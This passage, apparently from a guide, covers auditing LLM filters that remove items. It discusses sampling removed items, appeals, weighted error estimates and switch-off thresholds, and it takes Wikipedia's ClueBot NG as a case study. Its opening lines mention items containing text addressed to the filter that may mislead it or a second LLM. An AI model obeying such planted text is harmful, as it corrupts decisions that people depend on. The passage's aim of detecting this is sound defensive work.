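To catch rarer cases, the auditor can look for removed items that contain text addressed to the filter, or that the filter judges differently when one reassuring passage is left out. The auditor can also check a source's removed items when their number suddenly rises. A person should make the final judgement, because text that misled the filter may also mislead a second LLM.

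### A routine for running the filter

An audit can only repair the damage if the removed items still exist. The software should keep each original together with the filter's answer and the version of the model and prompt that produced it. If a prompt change is later found to have caused wrong removals, the designer can then restore everything that version removed. The software also has to keep the items until the audit. If it deletes each item after 30 days and the audit is quarterly, about two thirds of the removed items will be gone before anyone samples them.

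Appeals help when somebody outside the process knows and cares about the removal. A job applicant can appeal if the company discloses that software rejected the application, but nobody will appeal the removal of a code warning. The person who hears the appeal needs the power to restore the item and should judge the item before reading the model's reasons for removing it. The number of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate because people with time, confidence and a good command of the language are more likely to appeal, so a group that rarely appeals may still have the highest rate of wrongful removals.

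Targeted samples cover the removed items most likely to be errors, such as those just above the removal threshold, those from a new source, or those that a second model would keep. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a sample of the last kind. Four screening workflows had all rejected the same 209 of 1,131 records, so nobody retrieved the full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209. When the researchers reread those 13 abstracts, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but 2 should have gone forward to full-text reading. This found mistakes efficiently, but it gives no estimate of how many relevant records remain among the other 196.

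To combine targeted and random samples, the designer has to weight each by the number of removed items it represents. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 removed items scored close to the threshold. The auditor reads 750 of those and finds 9 real ones, then reads 750 of the other 90,000 and finds 1. Each group therefore contains about 120 real items, for a total of 240. Pooling the samples without weighting them would give 10 in 1,500, or an estimated total of 667.

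Before the filter starts, the designer should decide which audit results would lead to switching it off. Suppose elusion was 0.2% when the designer approved the filter, and an auditor reads 1,500 removed items each month. In a normal month, the auditor will find about 3 real items. One possible rule is to switch the filter off if the auditor finds 8 or more.

| True elusion | Chance of finding 8 or more in a month |
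|---:|---:|
| 0.2% (normal) | 1% |
| 0.4% | 26% |
| 0.8% | 91% |

This rule rarely causes a false alarm and quickly detects a fourfold increase in losses, but it often takes several months to detect a doubling. A second rule based on each quarter's total would help. A single serious loss, such as a missed alert about a real break-in, can also justify switching the filter off.

Some reasons to stop removing items can be detected without a sample. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a change in the prompt, the model or the mix of documents may call for a new validation, and until that is done the filter should leave every item in place. It should do the same when it exceeds its removal cap or when the queue changes enough to void a statistical guarantee. Readers then have 1,000 items to read instead of 238, so the team needs a plan for those days, such as reading the most severe warnings first.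 Without a plan, the team will be under strong pressure to leave a faulty filter running.

### ClueBot NG

Wikipedia has used a reversible filter since 2010. Volunteers built ClueBot NG, which scores new edits to the English Wikipedia and undoes those that look like vandalism. It uses an older kind of neural network, not an LLM. Its operators chose a limit of 0.1% on the share of good edits it should undo, then set the threshold to match. They report that it catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting, compared with about 55% at an earlier limit of 0.25%.

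Suppose 5,000 out of 100,000 edits are vandalism. The stricter limit saves up to about 140 more good edits from removal but leaves another 750 acts of vandalism for people to undo. It is therefore the better choice if undoing a good edit is more than about five times as bad as leaving an act of vandalism for a person to undo. Under the stricter limit, up to 95 of the bot's 2,095 removals would still be mistakes, or about one in 22.

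These mistakes are easy to reverse, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages and anyone can restore an edit. The bot leaves the editor a message that explains how to report an error. It also normally does not undo the same person's edits to a page twice in one day, so a restored edit usually stays until a human editor looks at it. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block it.

ClueBot NG gets more feedback than most filters because it works in public and notifies the people whose edits it undoes. But some newcomers may leave when the bot undoes their first edit, and no sample of the removed edits would show what they might have written later.
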